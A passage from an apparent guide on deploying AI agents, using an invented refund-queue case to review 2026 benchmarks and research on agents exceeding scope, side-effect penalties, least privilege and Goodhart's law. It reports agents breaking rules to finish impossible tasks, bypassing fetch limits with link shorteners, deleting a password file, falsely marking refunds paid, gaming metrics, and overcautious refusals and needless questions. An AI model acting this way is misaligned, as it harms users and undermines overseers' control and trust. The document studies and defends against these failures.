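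An agent that submitted the code had therefore crossed the boundary. This happened in 4.4 to 32.2 per cent of runs, depending on the model. An agent can also cross the boundary without finding the code, so a second model read the runs that had not produced one. Including the violations it found raised the range to 13 to 66 per cent. However, the second model flagged too many runs. A human expert agreed with 36 of 50 violations it had reported and found none in 50 runs it had cleared. Correcting for this error gives a range of about 4 to 62 per cent.

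Caldwell and colleagues caution that their rates are an upper bound on how often the same agents would break rules if a permitted route to the goal existed. The same caution applies to *Unfinished-Bench*, because in every task that has a rule, the rule conflicts with the goal. Neither benchmark can estimate how often agents break rules in ordinary work, where most tasks are feasible.

The two benchmarks use different models, tasks and software, so the gap between their results has several possible causes. In *ScopeBench*, a formal list of prohibitions worked no better overall than a casual message. Clear instructions are worth writing, but the manager shouldn't rely on them if the software can block the action.

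### Cases outside the benchmarks

Companies have reported similar behaviour on real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and others in which it used link-shortening services to get round limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic reports that the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

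Most of the unintended behaviors that Anthropic disclosed from its Claude evaluations involved what it calls persistence, according to a summary on a Korean developer forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). When Claude could not finish a task as given, it went around a limit instead of stopping. Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures by stating the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries more clearly. But users set ambiguous tasks every day, so Anthropic also relies on training and on separate programs that screen for harmful actions. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

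OpenAI similarly concluded, after an incident in July 2026 that Lee and colleagues summarise, that agents trained to be persistent rarely abandoned their tasks and increasingly used forbidden methods on those they couldn't solve. Anthropic, however, found that Claude had tried to stop the task in some of the incidents in which it attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Software that recognises such an attempt as a valid exit can end the run there.

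### The case for persistence

An agent that gives up at the first error message is not much use for a job with 400 parts. Agents also stop early and claim success, as Advani found in customer-service tasks. A reminder to continue may catch some of those failures. In the control tasks of *Unfinished-Bench*, where no rule blocked the task, models without persistence took the permitted action in 64 to 94 per cent of runs. The weakest of them, gpt-oss-20b, used none of the work tools in about a quarter of its control runs.

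Lee and colleagues did not run the control tasks with persistence. Their study therefore measures the harm that persistence does on blocked tasks, but not the good it does on feasible ones. A manager has to weigh both, and the balance depends on how many tasks are blocked. Write f for the share of requests that a rule blocks, v for the increase in violations that persistence causes on those requests, and L for the cost of a violation. On the other side, g is the increase in completed requests among the feasible ones, and V is the value of completing one. Persistence pays when

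(1 − f)gV > fvL

In the refund case, 12 of the 400 requests are blocked, so f is 3 per cent. Suppose, for illustration, that L is £500 and V is £5. In the benchmark's category for unauthorised transactions, persistence raised violations of document rules by 8.0 points. At that rate, a persistent agent would have to complete about an extra 25 per cent of the feasible requests to break even. When the user stated the rule, violations rose by 2.4 points, which lowers the break-even gain to about 7 per cent. These figures are averages over models that differ enormously, so the manager would need figures for the retailer's own model.

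A capable agent can also respect limits. GLM 5.3 took the permitted action in 94.3 per cent of control runs, more than any other model, and broke document rules in only 1 per cent of runs even with persistence. In *ScopeBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 completed more tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6 when no boundary applied (81 per cent against 71 per cent), yet crossed stated boundaries in fewer runs (30 per cent against 66 per cent). A low violation rate can also result from limited ability. Trinity Large Thinking had the lowest rate, 13 per cent, but completed only 12 per cent of the tasks when no boundary applied.

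The retailer can have the agent persist on feasible work but not on blocked work. The software would send the agent back only if a request had no valid exit, and the reminder would list the exits instead of just telling the agent to finish. This design follows from the evidence about reminders, but neither benchmark tested it.

### What a budget contains

An agent may fail to recognise that a task is impossible, so the software also needs a limit that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. This can be a limit on money, time or the number of steps.

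Limits on steps are easy to enforce but control cost only loosely. In *Unfinished-Bench*, persistence nearly doubled the median number of tool calls per run, from 22 to 41, but more than tripled the median amount of text the models read, from 255,000 to 934,000 tokens. An agent typically rereads much of its history at each step, so later steps cost more than earlier ones. For GLM 5.3, the median amount read rose from 376,000 to 2,143,000 tokens. This model almost never broke a rule, so nearly all the extra reading was in runs where it correctly stopped. A manager who wants to cap spending should therefore limit money or tokens as well as steps.

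Choosing the limit involves a judgement about when repeated failure makes another attempt a poor bet. Imagine that a customer has mistyped an order number and the agent searches by other details. In this invented example, there is an 80 per cent chance that the order is in the ledger. If it is there, each new search has a 50 per cent chance of finding it, independently of the others. After k failed searches, the chance that the order is there is

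0.8 × 0.5ᵏ / (0.8 × 0.5ᵏ + 0.2)

and the chance that the next search finds it is half of that.

| Failed searches | Chance that the order is there | Chance that the next search finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 40% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 33% | 17% |
| 4 | 20% | 10% |

If a search costs 10p and finding the order saves a clerk 80p of work, another search is worth running only if its chance of success is above 12.5 per cent. The chance falls below that after four failures, so the agent should stop there. There is still a one in five chance that the order exists, so the agent should record the request as out of budget, not infeasible. Otherwise the retailer might turn away a customer whose order a clerk could have found.

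An exhausted budget is equally weak evidence of how the agent behaved. Caldwell and colleagues allowed each run 100 tool calls and one hour. They describe agents that crossed the boundary, obtained the code, recognised that they had gone too far and withheld it, then searched for a permitted route until they ran out of turns. Their runs ended without a submitted code, as did those of agents that had never crossed the boundary.

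A limit on quantity also doesn't prevent a harmful action that takes a single step. An agent can release an unapproved payment with its first tool call, for a fraction of a penny in computing costs. To prevent this, the manager needs to limit the agent's permissions, for example by giving it an account that can't approve payments or use the emergency option. *Unfinished-Bench* gave the agent access to such options, as many real systems do for their staff.

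### The refund agent's exits

The 12 requests that failed Thursday's completion test all lack a required approval. Seven are refunds on orders more than a year old, which the payment system holds until the finance controller approves them. The agent had submitted these refunds and marked them as paid. The other five are refusals that depend on photos in suspected-fraud files, which only the head of fraud can release. Both approvers are away until Monday.

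Both rules were in the refund policy, and the manager now repeats them in the instructions:

> Refunds on orders more than a year old need the finance controller's approval, and only the head of fraud can release photos from a fraud file. Neither I nor the reviewers can give these approvals. If an approval is missing, mark the request "needs permission" and record the exact action that is waiting. Send each approver one message listing all the requests that need them, then carry on with the rest. Do not use the urgent-payment option or look for another way around the approval. Mark a request "infeasible" only if you can attach evidence that no permitted action or approval would settle it. If you reach a limit first, mark it "out of budget" and list what you tried. Stop when every request has passed the completion test or has one of these three labels. If some have not passed, report the run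 as partly complete, which is an acceptable result.

The software limits the agent to 30 tool calls per request, four searches for a missing order and £200 in model charges for the whole run. It also removes the urgent-payment option from the agent's account. The checking program accepts "needs permission" only if the payment system or the fraud file shows that an approval is outstanding, so the agent can't use the label to avoid a difficult claim.

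The manager scores the run by giving full credit for a completed request, partial credit for an exit that the program has confirmed, and a penalty for a false report or a broken rule. Confirmed exits earn only partial credit because the agent would otherwise gain nothing by finishing the harder requests.

On Thursday afternoon the agent corrects the seven false "paid" entries, marks all 12 requests "needs permission" and sends the two messages. Automatic replies confirm that neither approver will be back before Monday. The agent doesn't send reminders or wait until Friday's deadline. It reports 388 requests complete and 12 awaiting approval, and the software ends the run. The manager names a clerk to finish the 12 once the approvals arrive. One of the 388 passed the completion test only after the agent had merged two accounts in the customer's name, a change that nobody had requested and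 the test didn't cover.

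## Limiting side effects along the way

When the agent merged the two accounts, it deleted the delivery address on the older one. The manager could add "do not merge accounts" to the instructions, but next week the agent might close an old complaint or change a customer's email preferences to tidy a record. A list of forbidden actions covers only what its author thought of, but the refund task should leave almost everything in the retailer's systems unchanged. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) relates this difficulty to the frame problem, an old AI puzzle about how to state everything an action leaves unchanged.

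A prohibition can also rule out the task itself. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent can cross a room without breaking a vase, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. A ban on irreversible changes would protect the vase, but it would also stop the agent from making the omelette.

Researchers have tried to avoid such lists by penalising change in general. Security engineers more often grant an agent only the access its task requires.

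### Penalising change

Krakovna and colleagues give the general form of an impact penalty. At each step, the agent receives

r − β × d(current state; baseline state)

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β is the weight on that distance. With a suitable weight, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase, but not the reward for making the omelette.

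One simple choice for d is whether the agent could still return to the baseline. But this treats breaking one vase the same as breaking a hundred, so after the first breakage the agent has no reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which measures how many possibilities the agent has closed off:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

The sum runs over all N possible states s. In the simplest version, R(x; s) is the agent's highest possible probability of ever getting from state x to state s. Suppose a customer's records could be in 10 states, all reachable if the agent does nothing. If merging accounts erases an address and leaves only four states reachable, d is 6/10. If the agent could separate the accounts again and restore the address, d would be 0.

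Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, extended the idea from states to goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent some auxiliary goals and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, with later rewards discounted. The full reward is

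R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s)

Scale(s) is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, nothing). Dividing the penalty by it keeps the result from depending on the units of the auxiliary goals. If two goals are each worth 10 after the agent does nothing, and a merger leaves one at 10 but lowers the other to 4, the penalty is 6 and the scale is 20, so the agent loses 0.3λ.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that avoids shutdown can pursue every goal better than one that is switched off, so penalising only losses would not discourage it from avoiding shutdown.

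Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. In one, the agent could reach its goal by pushing a crate into a corner, leaving the crate permanently stuck. They generated the auxiliary goals at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. They argue that this works because damage tends to affect many goals at once, so protecting a few arbitrary goals also protects others.

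The weight λ still has to be chosen carefully, because the agent never finished the task when λ was above 1. Finishing ended the run, which reduced the value of every auxiliary goal to zero. The penalty for finishing therefore equalled the scale, and the reward for finishing was 1 − λ.

### The choice of baseline

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of distance measure. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a vase on a conveyor belt. In a 10-step version with invented numbers, the agent earns 1 point for lifting the vase off the belt at step 1. If the agent leaves the vase on the belt, the vase breaks at step 2. If the agent lifts the vase off and then puts it back, the vase breaks at step 3.

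A starting-state baseline is the world as it was at the beginning, when the vase was intact. An inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, with the vase broken from step 2. Suppose that, under either baseline, the agent loses 0.2 at every step where the vase's condition differs from the baseline. A stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so the agent loses 0.2 once for each action that changes what will happen to the vase.

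| What the agent does | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the vase on the belt | −1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescues the vase | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rescues the vase, then puts it back | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Under the inaction baseline, the agent scores highest by rescuing the vase, collecting the point and then putting the vase back so that it breaks. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting, and it appeared in their simulations whenever the agent was penalized for the rescue. A refund agent with the same incentive might pay a customer, collect its reward and then reverse the payment, because the customer would not have had the money if the agent had done nothing.

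The starting-state baseline gives the right answer for the vase but fails when other people are also making changes. In another simulation, the belt carries sushi to a hungry diner. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to keep the diner from eating it. In the refund week, customers will move house and place new orders, and a starting-state penalty would give the agent a reason to block those changes.

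The stepwise baseline avoids both problems, but only if the designer accounts for delayed effects. An agent that places a vase on the belt has not damaged it yet. When the vase later breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so a simple comparison never penalizes the agent for it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate the future with and without each action. This simulation needs a good model of the world, and they don't claim to have removed every bad incentive.

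These methods don't transfer easily to language models, because nobody can list every state of a retailer's systems or calculate the best achievable score on each auxiliary goal. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) still compare each action with a cautious default, but they replace the calculated values with scores from any available judge and adjust the weight as results come in. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes attainable utility preservation among five objectives for language-model agents. According to the paper, an approximation works for chats of about 4,000 tokens, but agents that use tools for hours will need richer training data. For a week of refunds, limits on access will be more useful to the manager.

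### Granting only what the task needs

Under the principle of least privilege, the software lets an agent do only what its task covers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to set these permissions for the current task instead of attaching them to a permanent agent identity.

A list of permitted changes can also be incomplete, but its omissions do less harm. If the manager forgets to permit a necessary change, a request stalls and someone notices, whereas the damage from a harmful change they forgot to forbid may go unnoticed for months.

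*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends setting limits at five levels. For the refund agent, these would cover which tools it can see, which of those the current step needs, the recipient and amount of each payment, how much of a customer's record a lookup returns, and what access it can pass to another agent. Software has to enforce these limits because agents often don't choose the tool with the least privilege they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30 per cent of cases.

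Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured the benefit of fitting permissions to the task. The experiment used 600 office tasks from an invented company, each labelled with the permissions it needed out of 15. Limiting an agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9 per cent of its unnecessary exposure, weighted by risk, compared with granting all 15. Adding a classifier that predicted the necessary permissions from the task description removed 84.4 per cent. However, the classifier denied at least one necessary permission in 21 per cent of the 100 test tasks, above the 10 per cent limit Noyan had set in advance. The 84.4 per cent figure also counts these wrongful denials as risk removed.

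### Reversible actions

An agent can safely have more freedom where someone can undo its mistakes. In the planning theory that *POLAR* (2026) draws on, an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the original state. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three stricter requirements for exact restoration:

1. Someone has recorded the previous state in full.
2. The person or agent responsible can write it back without anyone else's help.
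3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

By this standard, an agent can never fully undo an email to a customer. Reversing a payment may only compensate for it, because the customer might already have spent the money. The account merger could meet all three requirements if the software saved both records first and nobody outside the retailer acted on the change.

Waghmare and Sufi also show that restoring a saved copy can itself do damage. In their file experiments, restoring the copy always recovered the original contents, but it erased any work someone else had added after the copy was made. A clerk who restores the merged accounts from Monday's backup could erase an address the customer entered on Wednesday.

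Agent software rarely includes any way to undo actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep memory between sessions, found an undo mechanism in only 27. Even fewer had one that could reverse outside effects such as payments.

### How often agents exceed their scope

In 2026, several teams measured the unrequested actions agents took when given ordinary requests, with no attacker involved. Most of these requests left the agent a permitted way to proceed, unlike the impossible tasks in the previous section.

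*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of authorised changes. After a run, a program replays the agent's changes on the original records and separately scores whether the agent reached the goal and whether it changed anything outside the list. In one task, a user asks the agent to answer a client's complaint by email. Four of the 11 models tested completed the task but also made an unauthorised comment on a related internal ticket.

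Across 2,211 runs, the models reached the goal in 89.2 per cent and made an unauthorised change in 15.2 per cent. Models with similar success rates could behave very differently. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both reached the goal in about 88 per cent of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9 per cent and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 per cent.

Violations were concentrated in ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward Alice's email when two emails fit the description. In these cases the agent should ask before changing anything, as the system prompt instructed. The models acted without asking in 38.8 per cent of runs on ambiguous tasks, and made unauthorised changes in 8.4 per cent of runs on the other tasks.

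This also affects the paper's finding that 12.8 per cent of successful runs included a violation. Ambiguous tasks have no goal to check, so every run on them counts as successful. On the 156 clear tasks, the figure is 4.1 per cent.

Whether the user authorised a change is partly a matter of opinion. Three people judged 106 of the possible changes without seeing the program's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the program on 72 of those. They reached no majority on the other 28.

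Coding agents have more ways to do damage because they can often delete any file on a machine. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents with various models on 500 scenarios, about 7,500 runs in all. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some obvious rubbish and an old file with the only copy of a live system's passwords. Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 deleted everything, including the password file.

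The software around the model made a large difference. Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its scope in 27.7 per cent of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1 per cent in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. The automatic scoring caught every violation that a human found in a sample of 50 runs, but about a quarter of the runs it flagged were false alarms, all from one type of scenario.

Qu and colleagues also tested the effect of stating the scope in the prompt. In 76 paired scenarios in Claude Code, removing that statement raised the violation rate from 0 to 17.1 per cent for the model GLM-4.6, and from 3.9 to 15.8 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. In the larger benchmark, where other features of the scenarios also varied, the effect for GLM-4.6 fell to 2.6 percentage points. A written scope is worth including, but the size of its benefit is uncertain.

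*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counts unauthorised reading as well as unauthorised changes. Its benchmark has 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut. For example, an agent has what it needs to draft a follow-up email, but it could search a manager's mailbox for more detail. The shortcuts involve data, tools, work beyond the request and activity after the task should have ended.

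The study covered 13 models and 25,207 trajectories. The models that finished at least 90 per cent of their tasks took an unauthorised step in 43 to 61 per cent of runs, most often by collecting data they didn't need. Among the eight models that made enough attempts to test whether tasks could be done within bounds, at least one run succeeded without a violation on 86 per cent of the tasks analysed.

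Cao and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use. They kept a task only if a shortcut appeared in at least two of eight trial runs by two models. One of those models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, later had the highest violation rate, possibly in part because of this selection. Human reviewers checked 20 tasks and found a workable permitted route in only 70 per cent of them.

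The three sets of rates therefore measure different things:

| Study | What counts as a violation | Where the agent could go wrong | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | A change outside the authorised list | Office tasks with built-in traps, 45 of them ambiguous | 5.5–25.9%, by model |
| Qu and colleagues | An unauthorised change, or an unauthorised reading of a sensitive file | Coding tasks in which a reckless agent does more damage than a careful one | 0.2–27.7%, by agent and model |
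| Cao and colleagues | Any call on a list of unauthorised ones, including calls that only read data | Tasks with shortcuts that had already tempted test models | 2.9–60.5%, by model |

Suppose the refund agent opens a customer's full purchase history without needing it and then pays the correct refund. Under SABench's rules, this would not be a violation, because nothing outside the task changed. Under Qu and colleagues' definition, it would be a violation only if the history was on the list of sensitive files. Cao and colleagues would count it as a violation if they had listed that lookup as unauthorised. A manager can use each study to compare the models or safeguards it covers, but can't use any of them to predict the violation rate in the refund queue.

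### The cost of caution

An agent can avoid exceeding its scope by doing nothing. In Cao and colleagues' study, Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest violation rate, 2.9 per cent, but completed only 27 per cent of its tasks. A framework that separates planning from execution cut Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's violation rate from 61 to 8 per cent, but among the runs that stayed within bounds, the share that completed the task fell from 94 to 23 per cent.

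*Task Success Is Not Enough* measures the same trade-off on 115 SABench tasks, 45 of them ambiguous. Three models were told to stop and ask before contacting an outsider or changing anything the user had not named. Violations fell by 52 to 71 per cent, but the share of runs reaching the goal also fell, by 13 to 17 percentage points. Because ambiguous tasks always count as reaching the goal, the whole drop comes from the 70 clear tasks, where the completion rate fell by 21 to 27 points. That is a large loss for a retailer whose requests are mostly clear.

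Having the agent list its intended changes before making them led to a loss of only 2 to 7 points, but the reduction in violations was statistically significant for just one of the three models. Some models were overcautious even without new instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest violation rate of the 11, and it also asked needless questions most often, in 17.3 per cent of runs on clear tasks.

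Approvals also take up people's time. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary agent runs and counted how many approval requests different rules would have triggered. A rule that distinguished only between reading and writing would have triggered 1,895, or about 1.6 per run. At that rate, the refund list would generate more than 600 requests.

Refusals can also make an agent more likely to refuse again. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that gave models legitimate tasks after showing them a history of refusals. After 20 examples, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly refused 14.8 per cent of those tasks, up from none, while Qwen3-30B-A3B refused 0.8 per cent. This is another reason to start each refund without the history of previous cases.

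Caution doesn't always reduce output, though. OpenHands had the lowest violation rates in Qu and colleagues' study and completed 74.8 per cent of tasks, slightly more than any of the other three agents. That comparison leaves out OpenHands runs that timed out, which may make its result look better than it was.

### The refund agent's permitted changes

The refund list is an easy case for least privilege because all 400 requests need the same few actions. The manager can write the permissions once, with no classifier to guess them for each task:

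> For each request on Monday's list, you may record a decision and its evidence in the ledger, pay the customer named on the order, add the case to the review queue, and email the customer about the claim. You may also send the approval messages described earlier. Do not change anything else, including customers' accounts, addresses and other orders. If a request seems to need another change, mark it "needs permission" and name the change. If you cannot tell which order a customer means, ask before you pay or refuse.

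The software enforces most of these limits. It removes the tool for merging accounts, and it accepts payments only for orders on the list and only up to the order price. Lookups return the order, the claim and the payment record, but not the customer's full history. The manager reads each request for an additional change.

The manager also needs a check for changes that these limits fail to prevent. Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSBENCH*, score office agents partly by comparing copies of a database from before and after each run. The retailer can do the same with Monday's backup, but a plain comparison would have the same weakness as the starting-state baseline: it would flag every customer who had moved house. The manager therefore combines it with the change log, which records the login behind each change:

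> No account without a request on Monday's list may contain a change made with the agent's login. A deleted account counts as changed.

In this invented case, the program finds three differences among the unrelated accounts after Thursday's run. Two are address changes that customers made themselves. The third is a missing account, which the log shows the agent merged into another on Wednesday. The run therefore fails this check, even though the refund passed the completion test.

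The program sends the failure to the manager instead of returning it to the agent. If the agent had to clear the failure before finishing, it would have a reason to reverse the merger itself and might erase something the customer had added since. A clerk compares the backup with the current record, separates the accounts and restores the missing address.

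## Checking that the metric still tracks the goal when it is optimised

The refund agent's completion test requires evidence for every refusal, but the checking program can't assess the quality of that evidence. Suppose the retailer uses the agent every month and keeps revising the agent's instructions to raise the share of requests that pass. That share could rise because the agent decides more claims correctly or because it attaches more plausible evidence to the same mistakes, so the manager needs to find out which is happening.

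### When a proxy is close enough

Call any way of handling the queue a policy. Let G(π) be the percentage of claims that policy π decides correctly, which is the goal, and let M(π) be its score on the metric. Suppose the two never differ by more than e points for any policy. If π_M is the policy with the highest score and π_G is the one that decides most claims correctly, then

G(π_M) ≥ M(π_M) − e ≥ M(π_G) − e ≥ G(π_G) − 2e

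The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because no policy scores higher on the metric than π_M. Choosing by the metric therefore loses at most 2e. If e is 4 percentage points, the manager loses at most 8, however hard anyone optimises.

The guarantee requires e to cover every policy the optimiser could choose, but the manager can measure the error only for policies that someone has tried. In this invented example, the metric is the percentage of requests closed, and 10 per cent of claims are invalid:

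| Policy | Tried before? | Closed | Decided correctly | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful clerk | Yes | 95% | 94% | 1 point |
| Fast clerk | Yes | 97% | 93% | 4 points |
| Refuse every claim | No | 100% | 10% | 90 points |

Choosing between the clerks by their closure rates lowers accuracy by one point, well within the bound. But an optimiser that can also refuse every claim will do so, and the clerks' records don't show this risk because neither clerk tried it. A small average error doesn't prevent this either, because an optimiser selects policies with high scores, and a large error in a policy's favour can give it one.

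Trained models have a similar problem. Maier, Maier and David (2025) point out in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers train a model on a limited sample of the situations it will meet, so it can learn features that just happen to accompany the right answer. For example, a model that recognises insects in natural photographs may fail when the background is unusual, because it has learned to associate insects with leaves.

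### Four ways a proxy fails

In 2018, Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise the four mechanisms.

A regressional failure occurs because a high score is partly luck. Suppose the manager tries 20 drafts of the agent's instructions on 50 past claims and keeps the draft with the highest score. The drafts' true accuracy varies around 90 per cent with a standard deviation of 2 points, and using only 50 claims adds a chance error of about 4 points. If both follow a normal distribution, the best estimate of the true accuracy of a draft that scored 98 per cent is

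90 + 2²/(2² + 4²) × (98 − 90) = 91.6

The draft is probably better than average, but most of its lead is due to luck. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest failure to deal with, because a calculation like this one corrects for it.

The correction relies on very large errors being sufficiently rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a metric that equals the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, optimising the metric does little harm. But if very large errors are rare but not negligible, and more common than equally large differences in the goal, the metric and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores. A manager who ranked refund decisions by the money they saved might find typing errors at the top, such as a £45 claim entered as £4,500.

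In an extremal failure, optimisation pushes the metric outside the range where it used to track the goal. Among clerks who take between four and ten minutes per claim, the faster ones may be more accurate because they have more experience. But an agent that takes five seconds may not have opened the customer's photo.

A causal failure occurs when the metric and the goal are correlated, but raising the metric does not advance the goal. Careful clerks might check more records and also write longer reasons for their decisions. If the manager rewards the agent for long reasons, it will write more without checking more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a learned scoring model gives longer answers higher scores, and optimisation produces longer answers that are no better.

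An adversarial failure occurs when someone or something exploits the metric. The completion test accepts a refusal if an order record is attached as evidence, so an agent could attach any order record without reading it. Customers might also learn what the agent checks and adjust their claims, which would be a second-order effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes adversarial failures as unlikely in its own experiments because its models weren't capable enough, and it warns that its results might not hold for more capable models.

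The right fix depends on why the metric stopped tracking the goal. Testing each draft on more claims reduces regressional error, but it would not show that longer reasons don't improve accuracy. To find that out, the manager has to vary the length of the reasons and see whether accuracy changes.

### When the metric leaves out something valuable

A metric can also measure one part of the goal perfectly and ignore the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world and an agent whose proxy covers only some of them. The person prefers more of each attribute, but they all draw on shared resources, so beyond some point the agent can raise one only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value.

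If the agent keeps raising the proxy and settles at a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the agent could lower it and use the freed resources to raise the proxy further.

The main theorem gives conditions under which this drives overall value below any level one cares to name:

1. For every level u, the feasible states with an overall value of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction makes the state either impossible or worse than u.
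2. At least one missing attribute can fall far enough.

The result holds for every incomplete proxy and every route the agent might take, provided that the proxy always rises with the attributes it covers and the agent maximises it as far as possible. If condition 1 fails, an agent can maximise at least one incomplete proxy without this result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, given some technical assumptions, condition 1 is met when each attribute matters less and less relative to its cost as it increases.

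A two-attribute example from the philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, can be adapted to the refund case. Let x be the quality of service in the refund queue and y the quality of work in the fraud queue, both in arbitrary units. Overall value is x + y, and the reviewers' limited time imposes the constraint

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each unit of quality takes twice as long as the one before. The agent's metric is x alone, and both queues start at 3.

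| Stage | Refund queue (x) | Fraud queue (y) | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| The agent uses up the spare time | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| It takes time from the fraud queue | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| It takes more | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| It takes still more | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |
| The fraud queue can fall further | 4.32 | −10.00 | −5.68 |

The metric rises at every stage, but overall value rises at first and then falls. Refund quality cannot exceed 4.32, because reaching that level takes all 20 units of time (2⁴·³² ≈ 20). The quality of fraud work, y, has no lower limit, so if it fell to −100, overall value would fall to about −96.

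Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that some changes to the set-up prevent this. If the agent must keep the missing attributes exactly as they were, every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in overall value. In the example, the agent would stop at 3.58 and 3.00. That total of 6.58 is only slightly below the best possible total of 6.64, or 3.32 for each queue. However, an agent can't easily hold constant the things nobody has listed, which is the difficulty with penalties for side effects.

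The person can also replace the proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the agent may waste resources, since it could wreck the fraud queue for a negligible gain in refunds before anyone intervened. In that case, switching the agent off at once gives the best guarantee. But if the agent never gives anything up except to raise the proxy, and changes things slowly enough for the person to switch the proxy in time, the person can guarantee improvement by always choosing the attributes that currently add most value for the resources they use. With the refund queue at 3.58 and the fraud queue at 3.00, another unit of time adds about 0.12 to overall value in refunds and 0.18 in fraud, so the manager should switch the metric to fraud.

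Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, under some further assumptions about the shape of the values and costs. At each step, the proxy covers the attributes that add the most and the least value for their cost, and the agent leaves everything else unchanged. Neth objects that this requires the person to measure every attribute and how much it matters, and that someone who could do that would have little need for a proxy.

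### How much the theorem proves

Neth also argues that condition 1 is the wrong explanation of proxy failure. The condition doesn't guarantee that optimisation makes anything worse than it was at the start. If both queues start at 2, overall value starts at 4. If fraud quality can't fall below 0, maximising x raises overall value to 4.25, even though the condition is met. The condition also excludes any scale of value with a lowest possible level, although a proxy can fail on such a scale too.

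Neth's replacement condition, Actual Balance, requires that some attribute missing from the proxy is currently above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. If both hold, an agent that maximises the proxy and settles at a final state will make things worse than they are now. The manager can judge whether the condition holds without assigning numbers to overall value. It is enough to believe that no improvement in refunds would make up for abandoning fraud work altogether.

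Both versions describe the eventual result of optimising without limit. The refund agent's objective gives no further reward after 400 requests, and caps like this one, or quantilizers, can end the work before the worst trade-offs occur. The agent could still take too much of the reviewers' time before it reaches 400, and the theorem gives no estimate of how soon that harm would begin.

### Whether proxies themselves are the problem

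A defender of proxies could argue that they are a reasonable response when a goal is hard to measure, and that the harm comes from pursuing them too hard. For example, people count steps because they can't measure health directly, and a walker who uses the count to decide whether to take the stairs may well become healthier.

Neth accepts that proxies can improve decisions in the short run and may be fine with limited optimisation. But he argues that anyone who wants to maximise something faces a dilemma, because a measure that includes everything they value is too complicated to write down, and one narrow enough to use will eventually lead them astray. He suggests pursuing a proxy only until things start to get worse, then stopping to look for a better one. This requires knowing only whether overall value is rising or falling, but that can be hard to tell when harm takes months to appear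 or has several possible causes.

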